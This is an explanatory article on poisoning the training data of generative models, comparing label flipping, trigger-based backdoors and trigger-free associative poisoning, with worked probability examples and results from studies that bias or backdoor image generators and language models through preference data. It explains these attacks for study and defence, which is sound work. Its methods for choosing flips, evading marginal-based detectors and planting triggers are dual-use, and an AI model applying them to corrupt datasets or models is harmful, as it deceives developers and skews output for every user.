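# Trigger-free bias attacks on generative models, compared with backdoor and label-flipping poisoning

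## Poisoned training data and the distribution a model learns

Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Security researchers first developed it against systems that sort things into categories. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms, and attacks on spam filters to 2008. Generative models, which produce text or pictures, are open to the same attacks. They are also open to a subtler kind that biases the output toward what the attacker wants for every user, although no single output need look wrong.

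In label flipping, an attacker leaves the training inputs as they are and changes the labels attached to them. For example, an attacker might swap captions in a set of photographs of hospital staff, so that some pictures of porters are captioned "a surgeon" and some pictures of surgeons "a porter". An image generator trained on this set will sometimes draw a porter when a user asks for a surgeon. Anyone who compares the photographs with their captions can find the errors.

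An attacker can also add an odd pair of symbols to a few dozen captions and replace their photographs with a company's logo, leaving the other captions correct. A model trained on this data produces ordinary pictures for ordinary requests, but produces the logo when a user types the two symbols. The symbols are a trigger, which is a word, phrase or pattern chosen to activate the planted behaviour when it appears in the input. The planted behaviour, which stays hidden until then, is a backdoor.

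A trigger-free attack affects a model's output on ordinary inputs, with nothing added when the model is in use. Suppose someone chooses or edits the photographs in a training set so that nearly all the doctors are men, while keeping the overall numbers of women and doctors as expected. Every caption is true and no photograph looks odd, but anyone who asks the trained model for a doctor will nearly always get a man.

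### What a generative model learns

A generative model learns a probability distribution over outputs, so two identical requests for "a doctor in a corridor" usually produce two different pictures. For a prompt *x*, the model makes some outputs *y* likely and others very unlikely. This distribution is usually written *p*(*y* | *x*), "the probability of *y* given *x*", and each picture is one draw from it. A language model builds its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Some image generators take no prompt and learn a distribution over pictures, *p*(*y*).

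Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until outputs like those in the training data become probable. A generative adversarial network, which trains two neural networks against each other, learns to generate new data "with the same statistics as the training set", according to Vassilev and colleagues. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, are likewise trained to match the probability distribution of their dataset. So the generator that draws nearly all doctors as men has learned its data correctly.

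A single picture of a male doctor does not show that a generator is biased, because the bias appears only in proportions across many outputs. If half the doctors should be women, an unbiased generator will draw ten men in a row about once in a thousand tries, while one that draws men 95 per cent of the time will do so in about six tries out of ten. To detect the bias, an observer has to know which attribute to check and count it over a fair number of outputs. By contrast, a single output can reveal a backdoor that produces a logo in response to two odd symbols, if someone happens to type them.

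### Who can reach the training data

Developers usually train a large model in stages, and different people can reach each of them.

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most data. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens to use computing power most efficiently. Nobody can read that much. Developers scrape the data from a wide range of public sources, so in principle anyone who can publish on a page the scraper visits can add to it. Some datasets are distributed only as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

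Fine-tuning adapts the pre-trained model to a task using a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. A person can inspect at least some of the set, but each example has more influence on the model. The people who write or collect the examples have access to this data, and there may be many of them, since developers sometimes rely on large groups of contributors. Companies that build on someone else's model often do their own fine-tuning, with their own data or a public dataset.

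In preference training, people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the best one. The developer trains a second model to predict those judgements, then trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A contributor can influence the main model without writing any text, by repeatedly preferring one kind of answer.

Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, list practical ways to poison training data: joining an open data collection, adding samples to a crowdsourced one, releasing a poisoned dataset as open source, or using insider or illicit access. The attacker in their study knows the training dataset and can change samples in it, but doesn't know the model's design and takes no part in training. Model poisoning is a separate class of attack, in which a stronger attacker edits the model's parameters directly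 or distributes a doctored model, and doesn't need the data.

It is uncertain how often these attacks happen. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires some control over training. The documented cases they give involve systems that kept learning after release: Google's spam filter, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew in 2016 after less than 24 hours of contact with Twitter users. People noticed these cases, but they would be much less likely to notice a modest shift in how a model portrays a profession. The absence of such shifts from the documented cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried to cause one.

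### Counting doctors and men

We can describe what the attacker changes with three kinds of probability. Suppose the hospital collection holds 1,000 photographs, each of one person. The numbers in the table are invented. The count before each arrow is from the clean data, and the count after it is from the poisoned data.

| | Man | Woman | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor** | 200 → 380 | 200 → 20 | 400 |
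| **Other staff** | 300 → 120 | 300 → 480 | 600 |
| **Total** | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The marginal probability of a feature is how often it occurs, regardless of the other features. It comes from the totals in the margins of the table. Of the 1,000 photographs, 400 show a doctor, so *P*(doctor) = 0.4, and likewise *P*(man) = 0.5. A joint probability is how often a combination of features occurs, and comes from a single cell. In the clean data, *P*(doctor, man) = 200/1,000 = 0.2. A conditional probability is how often one feature occurs among the photographs that have another. Of the 400 doctors in the clean data, 200 are men, so *P*(man | doctor) = 200/400 = 0.5.

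In the clean data, the joint probability equals the product of the two marginals, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The features are therefore independent, so knowing that someone is a doctor does not change the probability that the person is a man. After the attack, the joint probability is 0.38 and *P*(man | doctor) is 380/400 = 0.95. The marginals are unchanged, so checking the share of women or the share of doctors in the collection would not reveal the attack. Attacks that change how often two features occur together, but not how often each occurs, are called associative poisoning.

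A trigger-free attacker does not have to be so careful with the totals, but ignoring them can mean adding far more photographs. To bring men to 95 per cent of doctors only by adding photographs of male doctors, the attacker would need 3,600 of them, and men would then make up 89 per cent of the whole collection. Rearranging the cells achieves the same share with changes to 360 photographs. That is still a large part of a set of 1,000, but bringing men to 55 per cent of doctors takes only 40 changes.

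Mohus and colleagues use the same distinction to rank attacks roughly by stealth, according to what information a deliberately crude detector would need about the clean dataset. A level-0 attack changes the number of samples, so the detector needs only the original count. A level-1 attack changes the distribution of one feature, so the detector needs the marginals. A level-2 attack leaves the marginals unchanged, so the detector needs the joint probabilities of all pairs of features. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are 4,950 pairs to check instead of 100 marginals. The paper describes the computation as growing exponentially with the number of features, but by its own formula the computation at level 2 grows with the square, which a computer can manage for quite large numbers of features. A more serious obstacle, which the paper also mentions, is that the attacker may pick a feature that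 nobody has labelled, in which case the detector has no joint probabilities for the affected pair.

### Three changes to one distribution

A model would learn *p*(*y* | *x*) from the clean data, but learns *q*(*y* | *x*) from the poisoned data. The families of attack differ in where *q* departs from *p*.

Label flipping leaves the inputs unchanged but makes some of the answers wrong. In a classifier, the photograph is the input and the label is the answer. In an image generator, the prompt is the input and the picture is the answer, so swapping captions pairs the prompt "a surgeon" with some pictures of porters. As a result, *q* gives non-negligible probability to pictures that would be very unlikely for that prompt under *p*.

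With a backdoor, *q* stays close to *p* on every prompt that lacks the trigger, but puts most of its probability on the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present. Tests with ordinary prompts will therefore find little or nothing. However, somebody has to get the trigger into the input. Vassilev and colleagues note that, of the attacks on predictive systems in the literature, only backdoors require control over both the training data and the data the model receives in use.

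With a trigger-free attack, *q* departs from *p* on prompts that ordinary people type, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything once training has begun. In the hospital example, a male doctor was already a likely picture under *p*, and *q* changes only the odds. Some attacks confine the change to prompts on a certain subject or in a certain writing style. These topic-activated attacks resemble backdoors but differ in how often the activating words appear in ordinary prompts. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a good trigger must be rare in normal use, or users will come across it by accident and become suspicious. A topic-activated attack instead depends on users raising the subject themselves.

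The names overlap because "label flipping" describes what the attacker does to the data, while "backdoor" and "trigger-free" describe when the effect appears. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to some inputs and flipping their labels. Plain label flipping is trigger-free, since it does its damage on ordinary inputs. But it leaves false pairs that a checker could in principle find one at a time, whereas every pair in the collection with the male doctors is true.

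### Where this fits in the NIST taxonomy

The March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues is the latest final version of the official vocabulary. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November 2026, open for comment until 18 December. It concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, which are models that act through software tools. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the older text uses "AI". According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use the new term.

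Vassilev and colleagues sort data poisoning mainly by its effect. Availability poisoning degrades a model on all inputs until it is unusable. Targeted poisoning changes the model's predictions on a few inputs the attacker has chosen, and backdoor poisoning changes them on inputs that contain a pattern. They treat label flipping as a technique that can be used for either availability or targeted poisoning.

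Trigger-free bias fits none of these categories well. It can reach every user, as availability poisoning does, but the model keeps working, so the usual check for an availability attack, watching for a drop in accuracy and similar scores, does not detect it. Its effect is also not limited to a few chosen inputs. The closest category in the taxonomy is subpopulation poisoning, a variant of targeted poisoning that affects every input from some group, such as all records that share certain features. But that variant comes from work on classifiers, where each affected input gets a wrong answer, and a picture of a male doctor is not a wrong answer to the prompt "a doctor".

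The chapter on generative models does not settle how to classify trigger-free bias. Its example of targeted poisoning is a model that gives bad output when a query contains a particular trigger word or phrase, which is hard to tell from a backdoor. The taxonomy defines an integrity violation more broadly, as an attack that forces a system to produce output that serves the attacker's objective, and its index for generative AI lists data poisoning under that heading without qualification. Trigger-free bias therefore belongs under integrity violations, but it has no narrower class of its own. Because the taxonomy attaches its defences to the narrower classes, an organisation that works through them will find advice on falling accuracy and hidden triggers but little on bias in otherwise good output.

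Prompt injection and unintended bias are easy to confuse with data poisoning. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in text that a trained model reads during use, such as a web page, and does not alter the training data. Unintended bias comes from data that were skewed when the developer collected them. The NIST taxonomy covers only failures that an adversary causes, so it excludes this kind of bias.

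Unintended bias and a trigger-free attack can still produce exactly the same *q*. If a generator draws 95 per cent of doctors as men, an investigator cannot tell from its pictures alone whether someone deliberately skewed the training photographs or the hospital's archive was already skewed. The investigator would need records of who changed the dataset and when, or reference data trusted to be unpoisoned to compare it with. For a scrape of the public web, neither may exist.

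## How label flipping and backdoors work

Researchers first developed label flipping and backdoors as attacks on classifiers, then adapted both to generative models. Label flipping requires less of the attacker, who only has to change existing labels.

### Random flips and chosen flips

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) gave an early account of label flipping in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*. A support vector machine is a classifier that draws a boundary between two kinds of example, such as spam and legitimate mail. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert what the classifier learns. As a partial remedy, they proposed a simple correction to the table of similarities between examples that the classifier uses to compute its boundary.

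Wrong labels also get into datasets by accident, and the crudest attack imitates these accidents by flipping labels at random. Suppose every label is 0 or 1, and *p* is the probability in the clean data that an input *x* has the label 1. The attacker flips a fraction *h* of all labels. An example now carries a 1 either because it had a 1 that the attacker left alone, or because it had a 0 that the attacker flipped:

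*P*′(*y* = 1 | *x*) = (1 − *h*)*p* + *h*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.2, this gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Rearranging the formula gives *P*′ − ½ = (1 − 2*h*)(*p* − ½), so random flips shrink every probability's distance from one half by the same factor, which is 0.6 here. If *h* is below one half, no probability crosses one half. A classifier that chooses the more likely label, and has enough data to estimate the probabilities well, will therefore choose the same labels as before.

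A generator lacks this protection because it samples from the distribution. For example, if 90 per cent of the recorded answers to a question are "yes", a language model trained on them after the random flips answers "no" 26 per cent of the time instead of 10.

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do much more with the same number of flips. In a set of 1,000 examples, *h* = 0.2 means 200 flips. If the attacker uses all of them on 250 examples about one group of people, the flipped fraction within that group is 0.8, and *P*′ falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The classifier's answer for that group reverses, while the labels on the other 750 examples are unchanged. Later work on classifiers treated the choice as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the set of flips, up to a fixed number, that gives the trained classifier the largest error.

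### Reversed choices in preference training

In a text-to-image model, the caption serves as the label, as in the swapped photographs of surgeons and porters. In preference training, the label is the annotator's choice between two answers. An attacker who reverses a choice leaves the prompt and both answers unchanged, so a reviewer has no odd text to find. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, consider this arguably the most realistic attack on the preference stage, because a malicious annotator controls only the choice.

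Developers usually model these choices with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score, or reward, *r*, and sets the probability that an annotator prefers answer *y* to answer *z* at

*P*(*y* preferred to *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))

Training fits the rewards to the recorded choices. If 90 per cent of annotators prefer *y*, the gap between the two rewards is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Random flips at *h* = 0.2 reduce the gap to ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05, so the model still learns to favour *y*, but less strongly. Chosen flips that lower the share to 26 per cent change the gap to about −1.05, and training pushes the model toward the answer that most annotators rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which most of the recent experiments use, trains the language model directly on the pairs without a separate reward model, but it uses the same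 formula.

Chosen flips can also aim at a particular behaviour. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, show how this works in a simplified "log-linear" model, which scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features. Training adjusts the weights by following the gradient, a vector that gives the direction in which the training error changes fastest. They prove that reversing one pair always adds the same vector to the gradient, whatever the weights are at that moment:

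Δ*g* = *o* β (ψ(*a*) − ψ(*a*′))

Here ψ lists the features of an answer, *a* and *a*′ are the two answers in the pair, *o* is +1 or −1 depending on which one the annotator preferred, and β is a setting of the training method. Each pair thus gives the attacker a vector of known length and direction. The attacker picks a set of pairs whose vectors cancel the gradient at the weights they want the model to have, so that training settles there. Vectors picked at random mostly add up to one that opposes the clean pairs' shared effect on the model, which weakens the training without steering it toward a new result.

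The same analysis gives a minimum number of flips. Because the features have a length of at most 1, one flip moves the gradient by at most 2β. If *g*† is the gradient that the clean data produce at the attacker's target, the attacker needs at least ‖*g*†‖/(2β) flips. With β = 0.1 and a gradient of length 20, that is 100 flips. A target further from the model that the clean data would produce usually has a larger gradient and so requires more flips. The target may also be unreachable, since there may be no set of available pairs whose flips produce the required change in the gradient, and deciding whether such a set exists is computationally hard in general. Real language models are not log-linear, and Yang and colleagues note that the effect of a flip in other models generally changes as the weights change. Attackers can therefore plan less exactly on real models than this theory suggests.

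### Consistent reversals produce a bias without a trigger

If the reversed labels all favour the same property, the model learns to produce answers with that property generally. Kusaka and colleagues tested this with answer length. They used an existing attack, RLHFPoison, to select and reverse 5 per cent of the labels in two public preference datasets so that training would favour longer answers. They trained three open models with DPO on the altered data and, separately, on the original data, then compared the lengths of their answers to the same test prompts, which contained no trigger.

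| Average increase in answer length | PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 pairs) | HH-RLHF (160,800 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| **Phi-3.5-mini** | 44% | 55% |
| **Llama-2-7b** | 29% | 108% |
| **Llama-2-13b** | 25% | 163% |

The increase appeared in all six cases, but the largest figure is also the least certain, with a standard error of 55 percentage points. The measure averages the percentage increase on each prompt, so prompts that the clean model answered very briefly can strongly affect it. Length is a harmless property to bias, but the method doesn't require the property to be harmless.

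Five per cent of HH-RLHF is about 8,000 labels, more than a single annotator would normally supply. Kusaka and colleagues therefore looked for smaller sets of flips with the same effect. In their analysis, a reward model scores answers on a few thousand features, while the dataset holds tens of thousands of pairs or more, so many different sets of flips lead to the same rewards. A standard optimisation program can search for the smallest. On HH-RLHF, this reduced the number of flips by 20 to 30 per cent but weakened the attack. For Phi-3.5-mini, the increase in length dropped from 55 to 27 per cent. On a third dataset of only 3,820 pairs, the method did not reduce the number of flips.

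Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, confined the reversals to one subject. Their attacker runs or tampers with a software platform that other people use for preference training. A classifier on the platform picks out the pairs that contain hate speech, and the platform reverses the choices in some or all of them. The researchers tested the attack on 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF, a quarter of which contained hate speech, and trained two small reward models on the altered data. When every hate-speech pair was reversed, one model's accuracy on a general test set fell from 65.7 to 59.1 per cent, and the other's from 66.7 to 63.4. When a quarter of the hate-speech pairs were reversed, accuracy fell by only about two points and one point, respectively.

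They then used the altered reward models to train three sizes of GPT-2, an old and small language model, and scored its answers with the unaltered reward model. The scores tended to fall, most clearly when the platform had reversed all the hate-speech pairs, although the largest GPT-2 followed a different pattern from the other two. This is evidence that answers to ordinary prompts about the targeted subject shifted, but the scores are a crude measure because the unaltered reward model matched the human choice in only two-thirds of the test pairs.

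Shi, Xie and colleagues got a more selective effect in *SAFER* (2025) by choosing pairs according to what a reward model had learned from them. They trained a reward model on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret, to find 32 features related to safety. They ranked the pairs by how strongly each one reinforced safe behaviour. When they reversed a small number of the top-ranked pairs and trained new reward models, the safety score fell substantially but the score for general chat hardly moved, so a developer who checked only the chat score would have missed the attack.

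Consistent feedback can also teach a model false statements. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) mixed 200 poisoned examples into a training set of 2,000, rewarding a 7-billion-parameter model for false statements about invented entities. The model then chose the false statement in 97 per cent of multiple-choice trials and produced it in 93 per cent of open questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. These figures apply to an attacker who can insert examples directly. The paper also describes a weaker attacker, an ordinary user who asks the model to flip a coin and give either the true or the false statement, then clicks approval whenever the false one comes up. This user doesn't change anyone else's labels, but if the developer trains on the feedback, the effect reaches all users.

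Malicious reversals are hard to pick out because honest datasets already contain many wrong choices. *RLTHF* (2025) reports an experiment that reversed the 25 per cent of HH-RLHF choices with which a model disagreed. DPO gave better results with the reversed choices than with the originals, and the paper concludes that the reversal corrected more labels than it spoiled. If that is right, more than one in eight of the original choices was wrong, so an extra 5 per cent of malicious reversals would not look unusual by quantity alone. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) points out that existing methods for training on unreliable preferences mainly address random errors or shifts in the data, not deliberate errors.

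### A second task behind a trigger

The modern study of backdoors in neural networks began with *BadNets*, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published in 2017. In one experiment, they trained a system to recognise American traffic signs, using training data that included pictures of stop signs with a small sticker, labelled as speed-limit signs. The trained system classified ordinary signs about as well as one trained without those pictures, but it classified stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs.

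A backdoor attacker has two aims: normal behaviour when the trigger is absent and chosen behaviour when it is present. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, describe this as training one model for two tasks. If θ* is the backdoored model, then

- θ*(*x*) = *y*, the correct answer, for every ordinary input *x*;
- θ*(*x**) = *y**, the attacker's answer, for every input *x** that contains the trigger.

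In their own attack, the attacker tampers with the code that computes the training error, so that it adds the error on the backdoor task to the error on the main task. Poisoned data achieve something similar without any access to the code. If a fraction ε of the training examples is poisoned, the average error that training tries to reduce is

(1 − ε) × (error on clean examples) + ε × (error on poisoned examples)

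A model can make both loss terms small because the trigger separates the inputs that need one answer from those that need the other. The two tasks conflict only on inputs that contain the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that these inputs must be a small subset of all inputs for the model to perform both tasks well.

In the earlier example of two odd symbols and a company's logo, the poisoned captions have only the symbols in common. The symbols are therefore the only reliable clue to when the logo should appear, and training strengthens the connection between the symbols and the logo. The far more numerous ordinary pairs keep the rest of the model's behaviour normal. The logo appears only when someone types the symbols, so the developer finds nothing wrong in ordinary tests and releases the model. The number of poisoned examples may not need to grow with the dataset, since Hillel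 and colleagues cite a finding that their absolute count matters more than their share of the data. The common trigger also tends to make the poisoned examples resemble one another inside the model, and spectral and clustering defences rely on this resemblance.

Researchers judge a backdoor by its attack success rate and its clean performance. The attack success rate is the fraction of test prompts containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. If 188 of 200 such prompts produce the logo, the rate is 94 per cent. Clean performance is the model's score on ordinary prompts, which should match that of a model trained without the poison. When the planted behaviour can also occur naturally, researchers need to compare the attack success rate with how often the behaviour appears without the trigger. A model that criticises a politician in 40 per cent of answers after a trigger word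 shows no backdoor if it does so just as often without the word.

A trigger can be something that already occurs in some ordinary inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call these "semantic" triggers and distinguish them from patterns that an attacker must add to the input. In one of their examples, a system that rates film reviews classifies every review containing a certain name as positive. The attacker does not have to send the system anything, because reviewers write the name themselves, much as users raise the subject themselves in a topic-activated attack.

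### Backdoors in generative models

In a generative model, the behaviour an attacker chooses can be a whole picture or a way of writing. Two studies from 2023 illustrate how much access an attacker might need to plant such behaviour in an image model.

In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, Chou, Chen and Ho changed the training procedure. A diffusion model learns to draw by removing noise that the training procedure has added to pictures. For the poisoned examples, they mixed a trigger pattern into the added noise and trained the model to turn the result into a picture of the attacker's choice. The finished model draws normally from ordinary noise but draws the chosen picture when the starting noise contains the pattern. Someone who can only add files to a dataset could not carry out this attack. The attacker also has to control the starting noise, which a user of a text-to-image service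 doesn't normally handle.

Zhai, Dong and colleagues, in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, poisoned the text-image pairs used for fine-tuning and put the trigger in the prompt. Depending on the pairs, the trigger made the model add a patch to the picture, replace one kind of object with another, or change the style. This is much closer to what someone who only contributes data could do. However, they also added a term to the training loss to preserve the model's behaviour on clean prompts. An attacker with access to only the data would have to rely on clean pairs for that.

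Attackers can poison a language model through its preference data without changing the training procedure. RLHFPoison, which Kusaka and colleagues used to lengthen answers to all prompts, also has a backdoor version. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), which reviews the earlier work and calls the method RankPoison, reports that the backdoored model gave unusually long answers when a prompt began with a particular trigger word. Both versions produce the same bias, but the backdoor version limits it to prompts with the trigger. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) makes a similar comparison by planting favourable opinions of a person, religion or country with and without a trigger word.

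*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) shows that a model can learn a poisoned preference without acting on it much. The researchers ran DPO on data in which 10 per cent of the pairs were poisoned. The trigger was semantic. When a prompt concerned AI, the preferred answer expressed an unsolicited negative view of AI, while the rejected answer gave similar information without it. After training, both models they tested assigned a higher probability to the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but the attack success rates on new prompts were limited.

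They suggest this happens because DPO rewards a model for ranking one answer above another, not for making that answer likely. Suppose the attacker's answer has a probability of one in 10,000 and the rejected answer one in a million. The first is a hundred times as likely as the second, yet the model will hardly ever produce either. In experiments by Kusaka and colleagues, the lengthened answers did carry over to new prompts, possibly because every answer has a length, so a model can make its usual answers longer, whereas an unrequested opinion has to be added. No experiment here compares the two effects directly.

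### What the owner of a backdoor gains

A backdoor is hard to find by testing. If the trigger is a pair of symbols drawn from a set of 10,000, there are 100 million possible pairs, and a tester who tries them at random has almost no chance of finding the right one. But real backdoors may not require the exact trigger. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* reports that backdoored models often responded to variations of the trigger that had never appeared in training. This gives a tester more chances to set off the backdoor, but it also means that blocking the exact trigger word may not disable it.

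The attacker also controls when the backdoor activates. They can leave it unused for months, use it against one organisation, or place the trigger in a document that a particular person will ask the model to summarise. Everyone else gets ordinary answers, so they have no reason to report a problem. The attacker has less control with a semantic trigger, because any user who happens to write words that match it will activate the backdoor.

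## Changing which features appear together

An attacker using associative poisoning cannot choose when the effect appears, as they could with a backdoor. Mohus and colleagues, who introduced the attack, worked out its mathematics and tested it on two image generators. They describe it as a blend of older kinds of poisoning. Like a backdoor, it controls a fine detail of the output, but it works by shifting the statistics of the whole dataset. It also doesn't require control over training, which they consider necessary for a backdoor in a generative model.

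### Moving a share between four cells

Two yes-or-no features, *F*₁ and *F*₂, divide a dataset into four cells. *P*₁₁ is the share of samples with both features, *P*₁₀ the share with only the first, *P*₀₁ the share with only the second and *P*₀₀ the share with neither. The attacker picks a number ε and changes the four shares to

*P*₀₀ + ε,  *P*₀₁ − ε,  *P*₁₀ − ε,  *P*₁₁ + ε

In the paper's printed definition, *x* is the change in three of the cells and ε is the change in the fourth. The two must be equal, or the marginals would change. The features appear together more often when ε is positive and less often when it is negative. Since no share can fall below zero, ε must lie between −min(*P*₀₀, *P*₁₁) and min(*P*₀₁, *P*₁₀).

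The marginal probability of the first feature is *P*₁₀ + *P*₁₁ before the attack and (*P*₁₀ − ε) + (*P*₁₁ + ε) after it, so it doesn't change. The same is true of the second feature. In the hospital collection, the share of male doctors rose from 0.2 to 0.38, so ε was 0.18. The attacker changed 360 of the 1,000 photographs, a fraction of 2ε, because each of the two shrinking cells lost 180.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how strongly the two features go together. It is 1 if they always occur together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if every sample has exactly one of them:

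MCC = (*P*₀₀*P*₁₁ − *P*₀₁*P*₁₀) / *D*, where *D* = √(*P*(*F*₁) × (1 − *P*(*F*₁)) × *P*(*F*₂) × (1 − *P*(*F*₂)))

*D* depends only on the marginals, so the attack leaves it alone. Putting the new shares into the numerator gives

(*P*₀₀ + ε)(*P*₁₁ + ε) − (*P*₀₁ − ε)(*P*₁₀ − ε) = *P*₀₀*P*₁₁ − *P*₀₁*P*₁₀ + ε

because the ε² terms cancel and the four original shares add up to 1. The attack therefore raises the MCC by exactly ε/*D*, whatever its starting value. In the hospital collection *D* is about 0.245, and the MCC goes from 0 to 0.73.

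The two features become independent when the numerator is zero, which happens at ε = *P*₀₁*P*₁₀ − *P*₀₀*P*₁₁. This value always lies within the permitted range, so an attacker can erase a real association as well as invent a false one. In synthetic patient records, for example, erasing the association between a drug and its side effect could do as much harm as inventing a false one.

Mohus and colleagues also track mutual information, which measures how much one feature reveals about the other. It is zero for independent features and above zero otherwise, so it doesn't distinguish positive from negative associations. If two features start out independent, an attack in either direction raises their mutual information. If they start out negatively associated, a positive attack first lowers it to zero and then raises it.

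### High cheekbones and men

CelebA is a public collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. Mohus and colleagues use the labels for high cheekbones and being male to show the largest attack that one pair of features allows. The table gives shares of the training photographs before and after an attack with ε = 0.29.

| | Man | Woman | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
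| **High cheekbones** | 0.13 → 0.42 | 0.32 → 0.03 | 0.45 |
| **No high cheekbones** | 0.29 → 0 | 0.26 → 0.55 | 0.55 |
| **Total** | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1 |

The attack raises the share of men among faces with high cheekbones from 29 to 93 per cent and leaves no men without high cheekbones. The MCC rises from about −0.24 to about 0.94. The attacker has to replace 70,170 photographs, or 58 per cent of the training set. Weaker versions require proportionally fewer replacements. Making the two features independent, for example, takes an ε of 0.059, or about 12 per cent of the photographs. Since ε is a share of the dataset, the number of photographs the attacker has to replace grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

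The researchers swapped whole photographs rather than editing faces. They replaced photographs of women with high cheekbones with photographs of men with high cheekbones, and the same number of photographs of men without high cheekbones with photographs of women without them. The replacements came from about 40,500 photographs they had kept out of training, which limits the size of the attack. If these have the same proportions as the training set, only about 5,300 show men with high cheekbones, while the largest attack needs 35,085. Using each photograph once would bring the MCC to only about −0.06.

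An attacker could repeat each suitable photograph six or seven times, but a search for duplicates would find the poison. An attacker with a larger stock of faces would avoid this problem. Mohus and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also use deepfake methods to change one feature of a face and keep the others, at the risk of leaving visible flaws.

### Features on a scale, and more than two features

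Many features vary by degree, such as a picture's average redness. The attack swaps the values of these features between samples. Suppose one picture has average redness 0.2 and average greenness 0.9, and another has 0.8 and 0.3. Swapping their greenness gives (0.2, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.9), so the redder picture is now also the greener one. The swap doesn't change the set of greenness values in the collection, so their mean and spread stay the same.

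The covariance, which is the numerator of the usual (Pearson) correlation coefficient, changes by

(1/*n*)(*X*ᵢ − *X*ⱼ)(*Y*ⱼ − *Y*ᵢ)

where *n* is the number of samples, *X* is redness and *Y* is greenness. In this example the change is 0.36/*n*. An attacker can sort the pictures by redness and keep swapping the greenness of neighbours wherever this change is positive. The process ends when both features are in the same order, and no other arrangement of the same values has a higher correlation.

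Mohus and colleagues prove that no such rule exists for mutual information. A swap that raises the correlation can raise or lower the mutual information, depending on the rest of the dataset, so an attacker who looks at only two samples cannot tell which.

To attack more than two yes-or-no features, the attacker changes one pair at a time within groups of samples that agree on every other feature. This keeps the joint probabilities of all other pairs the same. The attacker goes through every pair this way, then repeats the round until no group can be changed further.

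This procedure makes every pair of features appear together more often. To make some pairs appear together less often, the attacker first inverts the labels of certain features, so that "man" becomes "not a man", then runs the procedure and inverts the labels back. This can't produce every set of associations, although the paper presents it as a way to do so. With three features, inverting labels makes either none or two of the three pairs less frequent, so an attacker who wants all three pairs to be less frequent needs a different method.

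The researchers did not test this version because the groups soon become too small to supply replacements as features are added. With ten features, each pair has 256 groups. With all 40 CelebA labels, each pair has about 275 billion possible groups, so almost all of them are empty.

### What the generators learned

The mathematics guarantees a change in the training data, but only an experiment can show how much of that change a model learns. Mohus and colleagues trained Diffusion-GAN, a generative adversarial network, and DDPM-IP, a diffusion model. They used images from CelebA and from Recipe1M, which pairs food photographs with ingredient lists, and shrank them all to 64 by 64 pixels. For each condition they trained ten clean and ten poisoned models, varying only the random starting point within each group. Each model took roughly four to eight days to train on one graphics processor.

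The researchers used classifiers to count features in the generated pictures because counting by hand would have taken too long. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the facial features and between 0.81 and 0.92 on the ingredients. The attack aimed to raise the association in every case.

| Pair of features | Generator | Mean MCC, clean | Mean MCC, poisoned |
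|---|---|---|---|
| **Mouth slightly open, lipstick** | Diffusion-GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| **High cheekbones, male** | Diffusion-GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| **Mouth slightly open, lipstick** | DDPM-IP | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| **High cheekbones, male** | DDPM-IP | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| **Olive oil, eggs** | Diffusion-GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |
| **Vanilla extract, baking soda** | Diffusion-GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |

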